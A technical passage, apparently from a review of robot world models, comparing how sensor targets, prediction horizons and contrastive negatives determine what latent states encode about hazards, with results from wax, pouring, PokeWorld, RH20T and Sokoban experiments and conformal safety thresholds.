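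The contrast in the wax experiment is sharper partly because of the scale used. The infrared probe made about a quarter as many errors as the colour probe (3.1% against 13.0%) and left about a quarter as much uncertainty. The information measure has the advantage that its zero point already accounts for how rare failures are.

A low value doesn't prove that a sensor is inadequate, because a linear probe can miss information that a more complex one would find. The hot plate results show that the bound is not exact, since adding colour to infrared appears to lower the information slightly, and adding a sensor can't lower the true value. The wax estimates come from only four test trajectories.

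### Learning about heat from colour images

The third filter gave the most surprising result in the wax experiment. Like the first, it received only colour images during use, but it lifted the pan in every trial. The only difference between the two was that the third filter's world model also had to reconstruct infrared images during training.

The extra target did not help the encoder detect the current danger in an image. The encoder's features removed 15% of the uncertainty about safety, compared with 22% for the colour-only model. But the latent state also draws on earlier images and actions, and the third model made better use of these.

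Kim and colleagues tested the latent states after five steps of history and again after a further 16 steps of prediction without new images. The following rates are calculated from the shares they report:

| World model | Safe moments called unsafe, now | Safe moments called unsafe, 16 steps ahead | Unsafe moments missed, 16 steps ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour only | 15% | 16% | 19% |
| Colour input, infrared target | 9% | 9% | 18% |
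| Colour and infrared input | 0.1% | 0.4% | 20% |

The two kinds of error seem to be swapped in the published table for the second model's forecasts. Only the reverse order, used here, gives the same share of unsafe moments as the other models' results.

All three models missed about a fifth of the future failures, so they differed mainly in their false alarms. Kim and colleagues summarize the results with the F1 score, which combines two kinds of error into one number. It was 0.921 for the current state of the colour-only model and 0.955 for the model with the infrared target. The score is not very informative here because they compute it for the safe class, and a classifier that called every moment safe would have scored about 0.946.

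The false alarms matter because one of them concerned lifting. Training on the infrared target penalized the model whenever it predicted the wrong temperature after a movement, so it had to learn how lifting the pan affects the wax. After training, the model could not estimate the wax's exact temperature, but it could predict that lifting the pan was safer than leaving it on the plate.

With infrared input, the filter intervened just before the brightness limit of 0.75. Without it, both colour-input filters intervened earlier and at much more variable temperatures. The colour-only filter intervened at an average brightness of 0.587, with a standard deviation of 0.303. The robot's default behaviour was to hold the pan over the plate indefinitely, so the trials did not penalize needless caution. A filter that lifted the pan immediately would also have had a perfect record.

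Using extra sensors only in training is an older idea. *Informed Dreamer*, a variant of DreamerV3, adds a loss for predicting the extra information from whichever sensors are available during use. *Privileged Sensing Scaffolds Reinforcement Learning* (2024) observes that this works best when those sensors make the information predictable. Colour images of wax make the effect of lifting predictable, but not the exact temperature. A newer method, *Reinformed Dreamer* (2026), matched or outperformed Informed Dreamer and ordinary Dreamer in all but four test environments. In one group of environments, an agent on a mountain received only noisy altitude readings during use, but also received its exact position and orientation during training. Reinformed Dreamer took about 20% longer to train than ordinary Dreamer.

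### A threshold for pouring

For the rice, Kim and colleagues used a simpler filter with a fixed fallback, such as holding the arm still. A learned policy proposes 16 actions at a time. The world model predicts the resulting states, and a classifier assigns each one a spill probability. If the highest probability, $p_{\max}$, is below a threshold $\epsilon$, the robot carries out the first eight actions and then checks a new proposal. Otherwise, it uses the fallback.

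They chose the threshold by *conformal prediction*, a method that uses errors on held-out examples to bound the error rate on new ones. For each of $n$ held-out action sequences that did cause a spill, they computed the score $s = 1 - p_{\max}$, which is high when the model overlooked the spill. Let $\hat q$ be the score at rank $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$, counting from the lowest, and set $\epsilon = 1 - \hat q$. Then

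$$P\big(p_{\max} < \epsilon \mid \text{the actions cause a spill}\big) \le \alpha$$

The guarantee follows from counting. With the $\alpha = 0.12$ they used and 50 held-out spills, $\hat q$ is the 45th-lowest score. If a new spill comes from the same distribution, its score is equally likely to take any of the 51 possible ranks when added to the 50 old scores. The probability that it exceeds $\hat q$ is therefore at most 6/51, or 11.8%.

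The calibrated threshold was 0.02 for the camera-only model and 0.24 for the model with touch. Because the camera-only model had given such low probabilities to real spills, its filter had to stop the robot whenever the predicted chance of a spill was 2% or more. Kim and colleagues describe this as the more conservative setting. The thresholds alone do not show how much more often the camera-only filter would stop the robot needlessly, since the two classifiers' raw probabilities may be on different scales.

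Calibration limits the harm from a prediction gap but doesn't remove the gap. The bound applies to spills on average, so one kind of spill could still go undetected every time, and the bound no longer holds if the robot gets a different bottle. This protection also depends on a fallback that works. Holding still prevents a spill whatever the model predicts about the rice, but the wax filter had to rely on its model to identify the safe action.

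### Touch as an input and touch as a target

The wax experiment changed the targets of one model in one task. In *What Can Latent World Models Know?*, Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026) varied inputs and targets separately in PokeWorld, a simulated environment where a round finger pushes and strikes an object on a flat surface. The object's mass, stiffness and *drag* (how quickly it loses speed when it slides freely) change from episode to episode, but its appearance stays the same. Touch readings include the average and peak force at each step, and *proprioception* supplies the finger's own position and velocity.

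Before testing a world model, Tan and colleagues checked whether each quantity could be estimated from the raw data. They trained or wrote dedicated estimators and measured $R^2$, the share of the variation that an estimator explains, where 0 is no better than guessing the average. The best estimators reached 0.86 for mass, 0.87 for stiffness and 0.89 for drag. So if a latent state lacks one of these quantities, the training objective is a more likely cause than the environment. But these estimators received the object's exact position from the simulator. With positions extracted from the images instead, the scores fell to 0.72 for mass, 0.78 for stiffness and 0.43 for drag.

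All the world models predicted their own next latent states and used SIGReg to prevent collapse. They differed in what the encoder received and in what else the model had to predict. Linear probes on the frozen models gave these $R^2$ values:

| Encoder input | Extra prediction targets | Stiffness | Mass | Object position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | None | −0.02 | 0.15 | 0.04 |
| Camera, touch, proprioception | None | −0.02 | 0.19 | not reported |
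| Camera | Proprioception | −0.02 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| Camera | Touch | 0.40 | 0.26 | 0.17 |
| Camera | Touch, proprioception | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.58 |
| Camera, touch, proprioception | Touch, proprioception | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.98 |

The stiffness and mass scores come from the first of two random seeds, and the second gave nearly the same values. The position scores come from models that predicted only one step ahead.

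The second and fourth rows show the main finding. The encoder that received every touch reading but never had to predict touch retained nothing about stiffness, while the encoder that received only images, but whose model had to predict touch, retained a good deal. Images contain some information about stiffness because it slightly alters how the object moves after an impact. Predicting proprioception left stiffness at chance, so having an extra prediction task does not by itself explain the result.

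This arrangement, with a camera as the input and another sensor as the target, is the one that worked for the wax. A stiff object and a soft one respond differently to the same blow, so a model must distinguish them to predict the force. Similarly, it must learn what lifting does to predict an infrared image. In both experiments, the target determined which consequences of an action the model had to learn, but the camera limited how precisely it could learn them.

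Tan and colleagues found the same effect when they replaced the latent target with pixel reconstruction. A probe predicted stiffness with an $R^2$ of 0.61 when touch remained a target, but again could not recover stiffness when the model was trained on pixel reconstruction alone.

Predicting touch helps only if the data include informative contacts. When 95% of the data was free sliding, the score for stiffness fell from 0.50 to 0.05 with the same objective. Stiffness also could not be recovered, even from the raw data, when the touch sensor reported only the average force over each step, because averaging removed the brief peak at impact. A robot that records contact forces ten times a second may lose the same information before training starts.

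### Longer horizons

The object in PokeWorld was large and always visible, yet the camera-only model in the first row barely encoded where it was. An object at rest adds almost nothing to one-step prediction error, so the encoder can drop it from both the input and the target. SIGReg does not prevent this. The block in the maze may have been lost for a similar reason, since it never moved.

Knowing the object's position is more useful when the model must predict further ahead. Over 16 steps, the finger may well strike the object, and where the object ends up depends on where it was. Tan and colleagues added networks that predicted the latent state 4 and 16 steps ahead, given the actions in between. The score for object position rose from 0.04 to 0.89 without any new sensor. Adding touch and proprioception as prediction targets raised it to 0.97.

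The direct 16-step forecast was also more accurate than a rollout that chained 16 one-step predictions. Its average error in the object's position was 0.10, compared with 0.19 for the rollout and 0.21 for assuming that nothing moved. Planners and safety filters usually rely on such rollouts, so a model trained for long horizons may still give them poor forecasts if they use only its one-step predictions.

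Even with all three prediction horizons, the full model scored 0.79 on velocity. Adding a separate network that estimated motion between successive images and passed it to the encoder raised the score to 0.88.

Lowering the weight of SIGReg from 0.3 to 0.005 raised the score for stiffness from 0.12 to 0.57 and reduced the 16-step prediction error from 0.128 to 0.095. Tan and colleagues explain that SIGReg spreads the few quantities that vary in this simple world across the whole latent state, which blurs fine differences. None of the models collapsed at the lower weights.

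### Contact forces on real robots

Tan and colleagues repeated the comparison on RH20T, a collection of recordings from real robot arms. The recordings don't include the mass or stiffness of the objects, so the team measured how well a probe could read the contact force at the arm's wrist. They also had the models predict the arm's position 16 steps ahead. The results for 4,258 episodes with one type of arm were:

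| Encoder input | Extra targets | Current force ($R^2$) | Position error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | None | −0.06 | 12.0 cm |
| Camera | Force, position | −0.04 | 10.4 cm |
| Camera, force, position | None | 0.15 | 2.7 cm |
| Camera, force, position | Force, position | 0.92 | 2.3 cm |

Assuming that the arm stayed still gave an error of 3.3 cm, so both camera-only models did worse than no prediction at all.

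The third row matters to anyone who adds a sensor to make a robot safer, because it shows that a model can learn to discard the sensor's readings. With an untrained copy of that encoder, which had random weights, a probe could read the force with a score above 0.9, because a random network passes much of its input through. Training reduced the score to 0.15, even though the model received the force at every step.

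A high score for the current force is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned anything. Tan and colleagues also tested forecasts of the force 0.4 seconds ahead, on tasks that were not in the training data. The full model did better than assuming the force would stay the same, and its score rose from 0.39 with 800 episodes to 0.51 with 4,258. The model with camera input and force targets never beat that assumption. The camera showed too little of the contact force, and adding more data did not make up for this. In PokeWorld, by contrast, the images contained enough traces of stiffness for the touch target to work.

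### Readable but not used

Touch and longer horizons barely improved the score for drag, which never exceeded about 0.13 under the standard prediction objectives. Pixel reconstruction did no better. The architecture was not the main obstacle, since the score rose to 0.45 when Tan and colleagues trained the same network to output the hidden quantities directly from labels. The network's 16-step forecasts stayed about as accurate as before.

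They suggest that the squared error itself is to blame. Let $h$ be the recent history and $y$ the quantity to predict, such as the object's next position. The forecast with the lowest expected squared error is the average

$$\hat y(h) = \mathbb{E}[y \mid h] = \int \mathbb{E}[y \mid h, \gamma]\; p(\gamma \mid h)\, d\gamma$$

where $\gamma$ is the drag. If a short history says little about $\gamma$, then $p(\gamma \mid h)$ is close to the distribution over all episodes, and the best forecast is roughly the one for typical drag. Encoding the drag of this particular object would hardly lower the loss. Stiffness is different because a single impact reveals it.

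The latent state can still capture a slow effect if the effect is simple to read from the raw data. In another version of PokeWorld, a constant force pushed the finger sideways throughout each episode. Probes on the world model scored 0.13, 0.39 and 0.65 for three increasing strengths of this force. A linear estimator on the raw data scored 0.13, 0.51 and 0.65, while a recurrent network, which combines evidence over time, scored at least 0.92 for all three. The world model had learned only about as much as a linear estimator could extract. A linear estimator can recover almost nothing about drag, because computing drag requires the ratio of successive speeds.

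Two attempts to make drag easier to learn produced a more troubling result. In the first, Tan and colleagues showed the model more episodes without contact, in which the object only slides and slows down:

| Share of the loss from sliding | 32% | 65% | 88% | 97% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drag ($R^2$) | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.27 |
| Error of sliding forecasts | 0.098 | 0.108 | 0.116 | 0.136 |
| Stiffness ($R^2$) | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

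The drag became easier to read as the forecasts that depend on it got worse. In the second attempt, the encoder received the logarithm of the object's speed, which falls in a straight line during a slide. This raised the score for drag from 0.08 to 0.33, but the forecast error was still 0.114, compared with 0.054 for a simple formula that assumes the median drag for every object.

A delivery robot's world model could have the same defect. Its latent state could encode the friction of a wet floor while its rollouts still use the braking distance for an average floor. An engineer who found the friction in the latent state might wrongly conclude that the model predicts longer braking distances on wet floors, and a safety filter based on the rollouts would brake too late.

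Conversely, some readable quantities make no difference to a task. Tan and colleagues used each model to plan how to push the object to a goal. The camera-only model without extra targets succeeded in 20% of episodes, the model with touch as a target in 38%, the model with proprioception as a target in 44%, and the full model in 57%. Unlike the proprioception target, the touch target made stiffness readable, but this task depended on knowing where the object was. The two targets would probably have ranked differently on a task with a limit on contact force.

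Wen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *JEPA-x*, found a gap between readability and use even for the position of an object. They trained a version of LeWorldModel on 22 combinations of objects and tabletop tasks in simulation. In one variant, the latent state also had to yield the true physical state, including the objects' positions. In another, which gives the paper its name, a second encoder turned the physical state into a latent state of its own. A shared dynamics network $g$ then had to predict both futures from either history:

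$$L = \sum_{m,n \in \{o,s\}} \big\lVert g(Z^m_t, a_t) - z^n_{t+1} \big\rVert^2$$

Here $o$ stands for images, $s$ for physical states and $Z_t$ for a short history of latent states, and a SIGReg term for each encoder prevents collapse. After training, only the image encoder and the dynamics network remain. To test the latent states separately from the dynamics network, Wen and colleagues froze each image encoder and trained a new predictor on it. They report the error of its rollouts relative to assuming that nothing changes:

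| Training | Object position ($R^2$) | Rollout error | Task success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images only | 0.978 | 0.361 | 53.6% |
| Images, plus reading out the physical state | 0.991 | 0.373 | 53.7% |
| JEPA-x | 0.978 | 0.104 | 78.2% |

Requiring the latent state to reveal the physical state made the position slightly more readable and changed little else. JEPA-x did not change readability but greatly improved the forecasts.

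Having the model predict the next physical state through a separate output did not help either, with success rates of 51% to 54%. Predicting touch through a separate output made a large difference in PokeWorld because the touch target supplied information that the latent state lacked. Here, the position could already be read from the latent state almost perfectly. The images-only model's problem was that its latent state did not change predictably under actions, and a separate output can predict the physical future without making the latent state more predictable.

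Better forecasts did not always lead to better control. JEPA-x reduced the rollout error in each of four simpler environments. Success rose from 75% to 95% in Two-Room and from 65% to 79% on the cube task, but changed by less than one percentage point in the other two. Wen and colleagues suggest that a forecast error matters only when it changes which action the planner ranks first.

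## Contrastive learning and the choice of negatives

A contrastive loss measures whether the model can pick the true next observation out of a set of candidates. The false candidates, called *negatives*, usually come from the same training batch. The encoder needs only the features that distinguish the true observation from the negatives, so the choice of negatives largely determines what the latent state keeps.

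### The best possible score

The contrastive loss $L_{\text{con}}$ introduced in the first section is usually called InfoNCE. A learned function $g(c, o)$ scores each candidate $o$ given $c = (z_t, a_t)$, the current latent state and action. The loss falls as the true successor's value of $\exp g(c, o)$ becomes a larger share of the sum over all candidates.

*Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* derives the score $g$ that minimizes this loss. Suppose the true successor comes from the distribution $p(o \mid c)$ and the negatives come from a distribution $q(o)$. If candidate $i$ is the true one, the probability of the whole set is $p(o_i \mid c)$ times the product of $q(o_j)$ over all the others. Comparing these probabilities for all $N$ candidates gives

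$$P(i \text{ is true}) = \frac{r(o_i)}{\sum_j r(o_j)}, \qquad r(o) = \frac{p(o \mid c)}{q(o)}$$

The loss is lowest when $\exp g$ is proportional to $r$, the ratio of an observation's probability as the successor to its probability as a negative.

Now split each image of the corridor into the wall colour $w$ and the cart's position $v$:

$$r(o) = \frac{p(w \mid c)}{q(w)} \cdot \frac{p(v \mid w, c)}{q(v \mid w)}$$

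If all candidates show the same wall colour, the first factor cancels, so recognizing the colour does not help. If every negative shows a different colour from the true successor, the first factor is zero for the negatives, because walls do not change colour between steps. The true successor then gets the whole share whatever the second factor is, so the encoder does not need to represent the cart.

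The table shows the lowest possible loss with eight candidates, if the cart's next position is predictable from its current one.

| Candidates | Code with wall colour only | Code with colour and cart |
|---|---|---|
| Eight corridors with different colours | 0 | 0 |
| Four corridors, two cart positions in each | 0.69 | 0 |
| One corridor, eight cart positions | 2.08 | 0 |

Random sampling rarely produces the kind of negative in the last row. If one recording in 10,000 shows the same corridor with the cart in a different place, a batch with 255 random negatives includes such a recording only about 2.5% of the time.

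The first row also shows why the sufficiency proof by Rakelly and colleagues gives little assurance here. Their proof requires a code with the maximum forward information. Once the wall colour has brought the loss to zero, adding more information cannot lower it further, even if the code is far from that maximum. In *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation*, Ryu, Yeddanapudi and colleagues (2025) argue that InfoNCE is not a valid estimator of mutual information. They added an extra class to the set of candidates, which made the estimates much more accurate but did not improve performance on later tasks. They conclude that contrastive learning works because it learns ratios like $r$, not because it measures information well.

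### Negatives from the same episode

The wall-colour problem occurs in practice. *Dual Contrastive Learning for Spatio-temporal Representation* (2022) reports that taking negatives from other videos makes an encoder favour the background over motion. *Contrastive Representations for Temporal Reasoning* (Ziarko, Bortkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) reports the same problem in Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes through a maze. Each level has its own walls, so the encoder could almost always identify the true pair from the walls alone. The codes for each level formed a tight cluster and contained little information about the boxes.

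They fixed this by drawing several pairs from each episode, so that some of the negatives show the same maze at a different time. To explain the effect, they let $X$ be the current state, $X_+$ a later one and $C$ the *context*, meaning whatever stays constant during an episode. If all negatives share the context, the loss measures the information that $X$ gives about $X_+$ when $C$ is already known. By the chain rule for mutual information,

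$$I(X_+; X \mid C) = I(X_+; X) + I(X_+; C \mid X) - I(X_+; C)$$

The middle term is zero if the current state shows the whole context, as it does in Sokoban. The objective then equals the ordinary one minus the information about the context. If the wall colour accounts for 4 bits of the information about the next image and the cart for another 3, the objective rewards all 7 bits when negatives come from other corridors, but only the 3 about the cart when they come from the same episode.

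The method did better than existing ones on four of five puzzles. It also solved the Rubik's Cube from any starting position without a separate search algorithm, although its solutions were longer. It doesn't need labels to separate context from the rest, and it helped even with the cube, which has no fixed context.

Drawing negatives from the same episode could weaken the representation of hazards that never move. In the corridor, the context includes the edge of the loading dock and the gate in front of it. Since all candidates from one episode show the same gate, recognizing it no longer helps the encoder pick the right one. Encoding the gate still helps when it affects what happens next, because a robot that drives on stops at a closed gate and passes through an open one. But this applies only to the few transitions that reach the gate, and a log of careful driving may not contain any.

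### Learning from video without actions

Negatives from the same episode also do not solve the problem of a background that moves. Misra, Saran and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Principled Representation Learning from Videos for Reinforcement Learning*, studied this problem for encoders that learn from video without recorded actions. They compared an autoencoder, which reconstructs each frame, with *forward modelling*, which predicts the frame $k$ steps later, and *temporal contrastive learning*, which classifies pairs of frames as real or false. The frames of a real pair are $k$ steps apart in one video, and those of a false pair come from two videos. With $y = 1$ for a real pair and $y = 0$ for a false one, the contrastive loss in their theory is

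$$L_{\text{pair}} = \big(y - g(E(o), k, o')\big)^2$$

Their experiments used a batched loss closer to InfoNCE.

Their first theorem covers environments where any noise is independent from one step to the next, like static on a camera. It has four main conditions:

- Every reachable state appears in the videos with at least some probability $\eta$.
- The behaviour in the videos does not depend on the noise.
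- The networks can express the ideal predictor.
- Any two states lead to different distributions of future frames. The smallest such difference is the *margin* $\beta$.

Forward modelling then recovers the true states up to a relabelling. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the chance that the encoder gives a frame the wrong code is at most

$$\frac{4S^3H^2}{\eta^2\beta}\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\ln\frac{|\mathcal F|\,|\Phi|}{\delta}}$$

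Here $S$ is the number of states, $H$ is the length of an episode, $n$ is the number of videos, and $|\mathcal F|$ and $|\Phi|$ are the numbers of predictors and encoders that training can choose from. An agent can learn a nearly optimal policy on these codes, and the number of episodes it needs does not depend on $|\Phi|$.

Contrastive learning has the same guarantee with its own margin, which lies between $\eta^2\beta/4H^2$ and $\beta$. Forward modelling therefore separates states at least as clearly as contrastive learning does, but it has to predict whole frames, which is harder than classifying pairs. Misra and colleagues left open whether autoencoders have such a guarantee.

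The guarantee is weak for rare hazards. The number of videos the formula requires, $n$, grows as $1/\eta^4$, so a state that is ten times as rare needs 10,000 times as many videos for the same bound. Real training may need far fewer, since the formula gives only an upper limit on the error. The margin condition also excludes cases such as the two corridor positions with the edge on opposite sides, which have identical futures under random steering.

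### The lower bound

Their third theorem concerns *exogenous noise*, such as geese walking past in the background. Like the cart, the geese are an exogenous variable, but in this definition the noise never affects the agent.

The proof uses a setup equivalent to a row of $d$ lamps, each on or off, of which the agent controls one. At each step, every other lamp switches with probability 1/3, and the agent in the videos chooses its actions so that its own lamp does too. The videos then have the same statistics whichever lamp the agent controls, so no amount of video reveals which one matters. An encoder that has to work in every case must record the state of all $d$ lamps, which takes $2^d$ different codes.

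For any tolerance $\varepsilon$ and any video-trained encoder with at most $2^{1/(4\varepsilon)-1}$ codes, there is an environment where the resulting policy falls short of the best one by more than $\varepsilon$. For $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the environment has 25 lamps and the limit is about 17 million codes. Neither more video nor more practice with the frozen encoder helps. The problem is easy with recorded actions, because the log shows which lamp responds to them.

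The states of twenty-five lamps take only 25 bits to record, which an encoder that outputs hundreds of numbers could hold. The theorem therefore mainly limits compact codes, and it describes the worst case. Misra and colleagues suggest that video may be enough when the agent's state predicts the next frame better than any other information of the same size.

### Diamonds on the screen

Misra and colleagues tested the theory in three simulated environments. In GridWorld, an agent on a 12-by-12 grid had 12 steps to reach a key and could see only the area around it. The other two were versions of ViZDoom, a first-person shooting game. In the basic version, the player had 300 steps to hit one monster. In the harder one, it faced several kinds of monster for up to 500 steps. They trained each encoder on video, froze it, and trained a policy on its codes, with three random seeds.

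They added exogenous noise by drawing ten coloured diamonds over the image. The diamonds started in random places in each episode and then followed a fixed path. For comparison, they trained ACRO, an encoder that learns to recover the agent's action from two frames and therefore needs recorded actions.

Without diamonds, forward modelling and contrastive learning both led to successful policies, while the autoencoder worked in ViZDoom but not in GridWorld. With moving diamonds, the contrastive encoder failed completely. Forward modelling still worked, though much less well in GridWorld, and it got worse as the diamonds became larger or more numerous. ACRO did best on every task, and its performance fell much less as the noise increased. When the diamonds appeared in new random places at every step, forward modelling and ACRO did almost as well as without them, so the difficulty comes from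 motion that is predictable over time rather than from clutter itself.

Misra and colleagues also trained decoders on the frozen codes to see what they contained. Images decoded from the contrastive codes showed the diamonds but often lacked the agent's surroundings, which the forward model's codes preserved.

ACRO's success does not make it a safe choice for hazards. It could discard the diamonds without loss because they were harmless. The falling fruit in the experiment by Rakelly and colleagues also moved independently of the agent, but there an objective based on recovering actions lost information the agent needed.

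### Why background motion can be enough

Misra and colleagues give a small example that isolates the cause. The agent's state is one bit and the background is another, and in the recorded data both flip at every step. Each observation contains an exact copy of both bits, plus $m$ noisy copies, $l$ of the background and $m-l$ of the state. Each noisy copy is correct 80% of the time.

Both bits have flipped in a real pair, while each bit in a false pair appears to have flipped half the time, by chance. The state and the background are therefore equally useful for telling real pairs from false ones. An encoder that keeps only the state has exactly the same contrastive loss as one that keeps only the background, even if the background affects just a few of the observed bits.

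For forward modelling, whether the encoder does better to keep the state or the background depends on the number of affected bits. The excess loss is $\ln 2 + 0.193\,l$ if it keeps the state and $\ln 2 + 0.193\,(m-l)$ if it keeps the background. With $m = 10$ and $l = 1$, these are 0.89 and 2.43, so keeping the state gives the lower loss. With $l = 9$ the values are reversed, and keeping the background gives the lower loss.

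An encoder with room for both bits would have a lower contrastive loss than one with either alone. But the benefit of each further bit shrinks quickly. If the encoder keeps $K$ independent bits that all flip predictably, a false pair matches the expected pattern with probability $2^{-K}$, and the lowest possible loss is

$$L_K = \frac{1}{2(2^K + 1)}$$

Adding the state to an empty code lowers the contrastive loss from 0.25 to 0.167, but adding it to a code that already holds ten background bits lowers the loss by only about 0.0002. Under forward modelling, adding the state lowers the loss by the same amount however much of the background the code already holds, because the model has to predict every part of the next frame. A contrastive model could likewise leave out the cart on a busy street, where passing traffic already identifies the next image.

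Drawing negatives from the same video would not prevent this, since the diamonds also show which frame comes next. Suitable negatives would show the same background at the same moment, but with the agent taking a different action. A simulator can produce them by replaying a scene with another action, but a log contains only the action the agent took.

### Contrastive losses in world models

World models usually do receive the actions, and contrastive versions are several years old. Kipf, van der Pol and Welling (2019), in *Contrastive Learning of Structured World Models*, divided the latent state into slots, one for each object, and trained it with

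$$L = d\big(z_t + T(z_t, a_t),\, z_{t+1}\big) + \max\big(0,\, \gamma - d(\tilde z_t, z_{t+1})\big)$$

Here $d$ is the squared distance, $T$ predicts the change that an action causes, and $\tilde z_t$ is the latent state of a randomly drawn observation. The second term pushes this false state away until the distance reaches the margin $\gamma = 1$ and has no effect beyond that. If one feature is enough to reach the margin, it can therefore make other features unnecessary for this term.

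Kipf and colleagues tested the models by predicting ten steps ahead and measuring how often the true latent state was the closest match to the prediction among many reference states.

| Environment | Contrastive model | Best autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Flat shapes on a grid | 99.9% | 6.5% |
| Blocks on a grid | 99.9% | 7.2% |
| Three bodies under gravity | 75.5% | 67.9% |
| Pong | 11.5% | 1.2% |
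| Space Invaders | 11.8% | 3.8% |

Replacing the contrastive loss with a pixel loss in the same architecture reduced the score to 1.4% for the shapes and 3.1% for the blocks. The grid worlds suited random negatives particularly well because scenes differed only in the objects' positions. The model could not distinguish identical objects. It also assumed a deterministic world with no hidden history, which rules out a cart that starts to roll by chance.

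A model can rank states well and still choose actions poorly. Ke, Didolkar and colleagues (2021), in *Systematic Evaluation of Causal Discovery in Visual Model Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained several architectures with either a contrastive loss or a likelihood loss, which scores predicted observations directly. Contrastive training gave better rankings in almost all cases for models that represent objects separately. Neither loss was consistently better for control, although contrastive models did much better in a few cases. In an environment where blocks had different weights and only a heavier block could push a lighter one, most models ranked states fairly well but did only slightly better than random actions at reaching a target arrangement.

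An early contrastive version of Dreamer also did worse than pixel reconstruction on most tasks. Li returned to the idea in September 2026 with the model mentioned in the first section, which compares the latent state and a sequence of actions with patches of a later image. Li tested it on three simulated control tasks with three random seeds. It eventually did about as well as the original Dreamer when the background was plain. It matched or exceeded Dreamer on two tasks when coloured balls bounced in the background, and did substantially better on all three when the background showed natural videos.

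These results seem to conflict with the failure that Misra and colleagues found, but the methods differ. Li's encoder also learns to predict rewards, its contrastive score includes the actions, and each patch has to be identified separately. Li attributes the results to the patches, but no experiment tests them alone. Reward prediction cannot be the whole explanation, because a third model with the same reward loss, which predicted later image features without negatives, failed with both kinds of moving background. However, that model's predictor did not receive the actions, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of negatives. No experiment included a hazard that was absent from the reward.

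Contrastive learning can also tie the latent state to a chosen measurement. In *Back to Parsimonious Latents*, Fu, Feng and colleagues (2026) map the features of a frozen image encoder to a smaller latent state and train part of it to match the robot's own joint positions and gripper state. The negatives are the physical states of other examples in the batch, so this part must keep whatever distinguishes one pose from another. The contrastive loss does not directly train it to represent a nearby cart or person. Fu and colleagues leave that information to the rest of the latent state, which they train to reconstruct the image features, and to losses that predict the future.

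### What temporal order reveals

Some changes, like a cup tipping over, happen in only one direction, so the order of observations in a log can reveal them without labels.

*When to Ask for Help* (2022) describes a classifier that uses this idea. It receives pairs of states that occurred within a fixed number of steps of each other and learns whether a transition is more likely than its reverse. If a log contains 50 slides to the left and 46 to the right, the ideal classifier gives the leftward order a probability of 50/96, or 52%. If the log contains 30 cups tipping over and none standing up again, it gives the tipping order a probability of 100%. A threshold then separates irreversible transitions from the others.

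The result depends on how the agent behaved. If the delivery robot always drove down the corridor and returned by another route, driving down the corridor would look irreversible. *Learning to Undo* (2025) criticizes the fixed time window, which misses returns that take longer, and the use of one threshold for all situations. It replaces the classifier with a running estimate from experience with an adjustable horizon. It also adds a way to roll the agent back to an earlier state, which is easy in a simulator but can't retrieve a physical robot that has fallen into a loading dock.

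*Made to Order* (2024) trains a model to put shuffled image frames in temporal order. Its loss also accepts the reverse of the true order as correct, because many changes could run either way. This helps the model find steady changes, but the loss would not distinguish a spreading puddle from a drying one.

Hu's model, which separated irreversible transitions so well in the comparison with LeWorldModel, builds temporal order into the contrastive loss itself. The true candidate is a later state from the same episode, and the score is the negative of a distance that depends on direction:

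$$d(x \to y) = \sum_i \max(0,\, y_i - x_i)$$

Suppose an upright cup has the code $(3, 1)$ and a tipped cup has the code $(1, 1)$. The distance from upright to tipped is 0, but the distance back is 2. Training lowers the first distance because a tipped cup often follows an upright one. It raises the second because an upright cup never follows a tipped one and so appears only as a negative. If a cup slides back and forth between two positions, training lowers the distance in both directions.

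Replacing the directed distance with an ordinary one, while keeping the same loss, lowered the score for detecting irreversible transitions from 0.95–1.00 to 0.43–0.86, so the direction matters as well as the choice of candidates. In one test, an agent that looked only one step ahead had to reach goals behind a cliff. It reached 87% of them and never fell when it used the directed distance, but reached none and fell in 64% of runs when it used LeWorldModel. Even with the directed distance, about a fifth of trials ended in a fall when an agent had to keep a pole upright while moving towards distant goals.

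Temporal order can also reveal a hazard before anything visibly goes wrong. In Hu's version of Sokoban, a box in a corner can never be moved again, although nothing in the image marks it as stuck. A robot that has passed its braking point is similar, provided the latent state includes its speed. But Hu's data came from random actions and included many failures. A log in which no robot passed its braking point contains no evidence that passing it is irreversible.

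An irreversible change is not necessarily dangerous. Handing over a parcel or breaking its seal is irreversible, but it is often what the robot should do. In Hu's Sokoban, pushing a box against a wall counts as irreversible, although in an ordinary puzzle the target may lie along that wall. Hazards can also be reversible. Wax that exceeds 72°C cools down again, so its temperature can rise and fall many times in a log, but every rise above the limit is still a hazard. Temporal order also does not identify the cause of a change, since a fallen cup stays down whether the robot pushed it or the cart hit the table.

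## Hazards caused by the agent and hazards caused by the environment

Whether an agent caused a hazard depends on how much more likely the hazard was under the agent's action than under a default action. This comparison can be expressed as a number, but the number depends on which default is chosen.

### A difference between two probabilities

Let $s$ be the true state, $a$ the action the agent took and $a_0$ a stated default action. The *causal contrast* is

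$$C(s,a) = P(\text{hazard} \mid s, a) - P(\text{hazard} \mid s, a_0)$$

Both probabilities start from the same state and cover the same stretch of time. A contrast near 1 means that the hazard is agent-caused. If the hazard is likely and the contrast is near 0, it is environment-caused. A negative contrast means that the action made the hazard less likely. With standing still as the default and invented probabilities, the three corridor accidents look like this:

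| Accident | Action taken | Hazard probability, action taken | Hazard probability, standing still | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The drop | Drive on | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.85 |
| The standing hit | Stand still | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |
| The crossing | Drive on | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.88 |

The cart is as likely to hit the robot when the robot is standing still as when it is crossing, so a model that predicts only the outcome of the action taken can't distinguish the two cases by cause.

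With the failure reward of −1 used earlier, the contrast is $Q(s,a_0) - Q(s,a)$, as long as both action values assume the same later behaviour. A latent state sufficient to compute these action values is therefore sufficient to compute the contrast without a separate record of cause, whichever action is the default.

### Averages and single accidents

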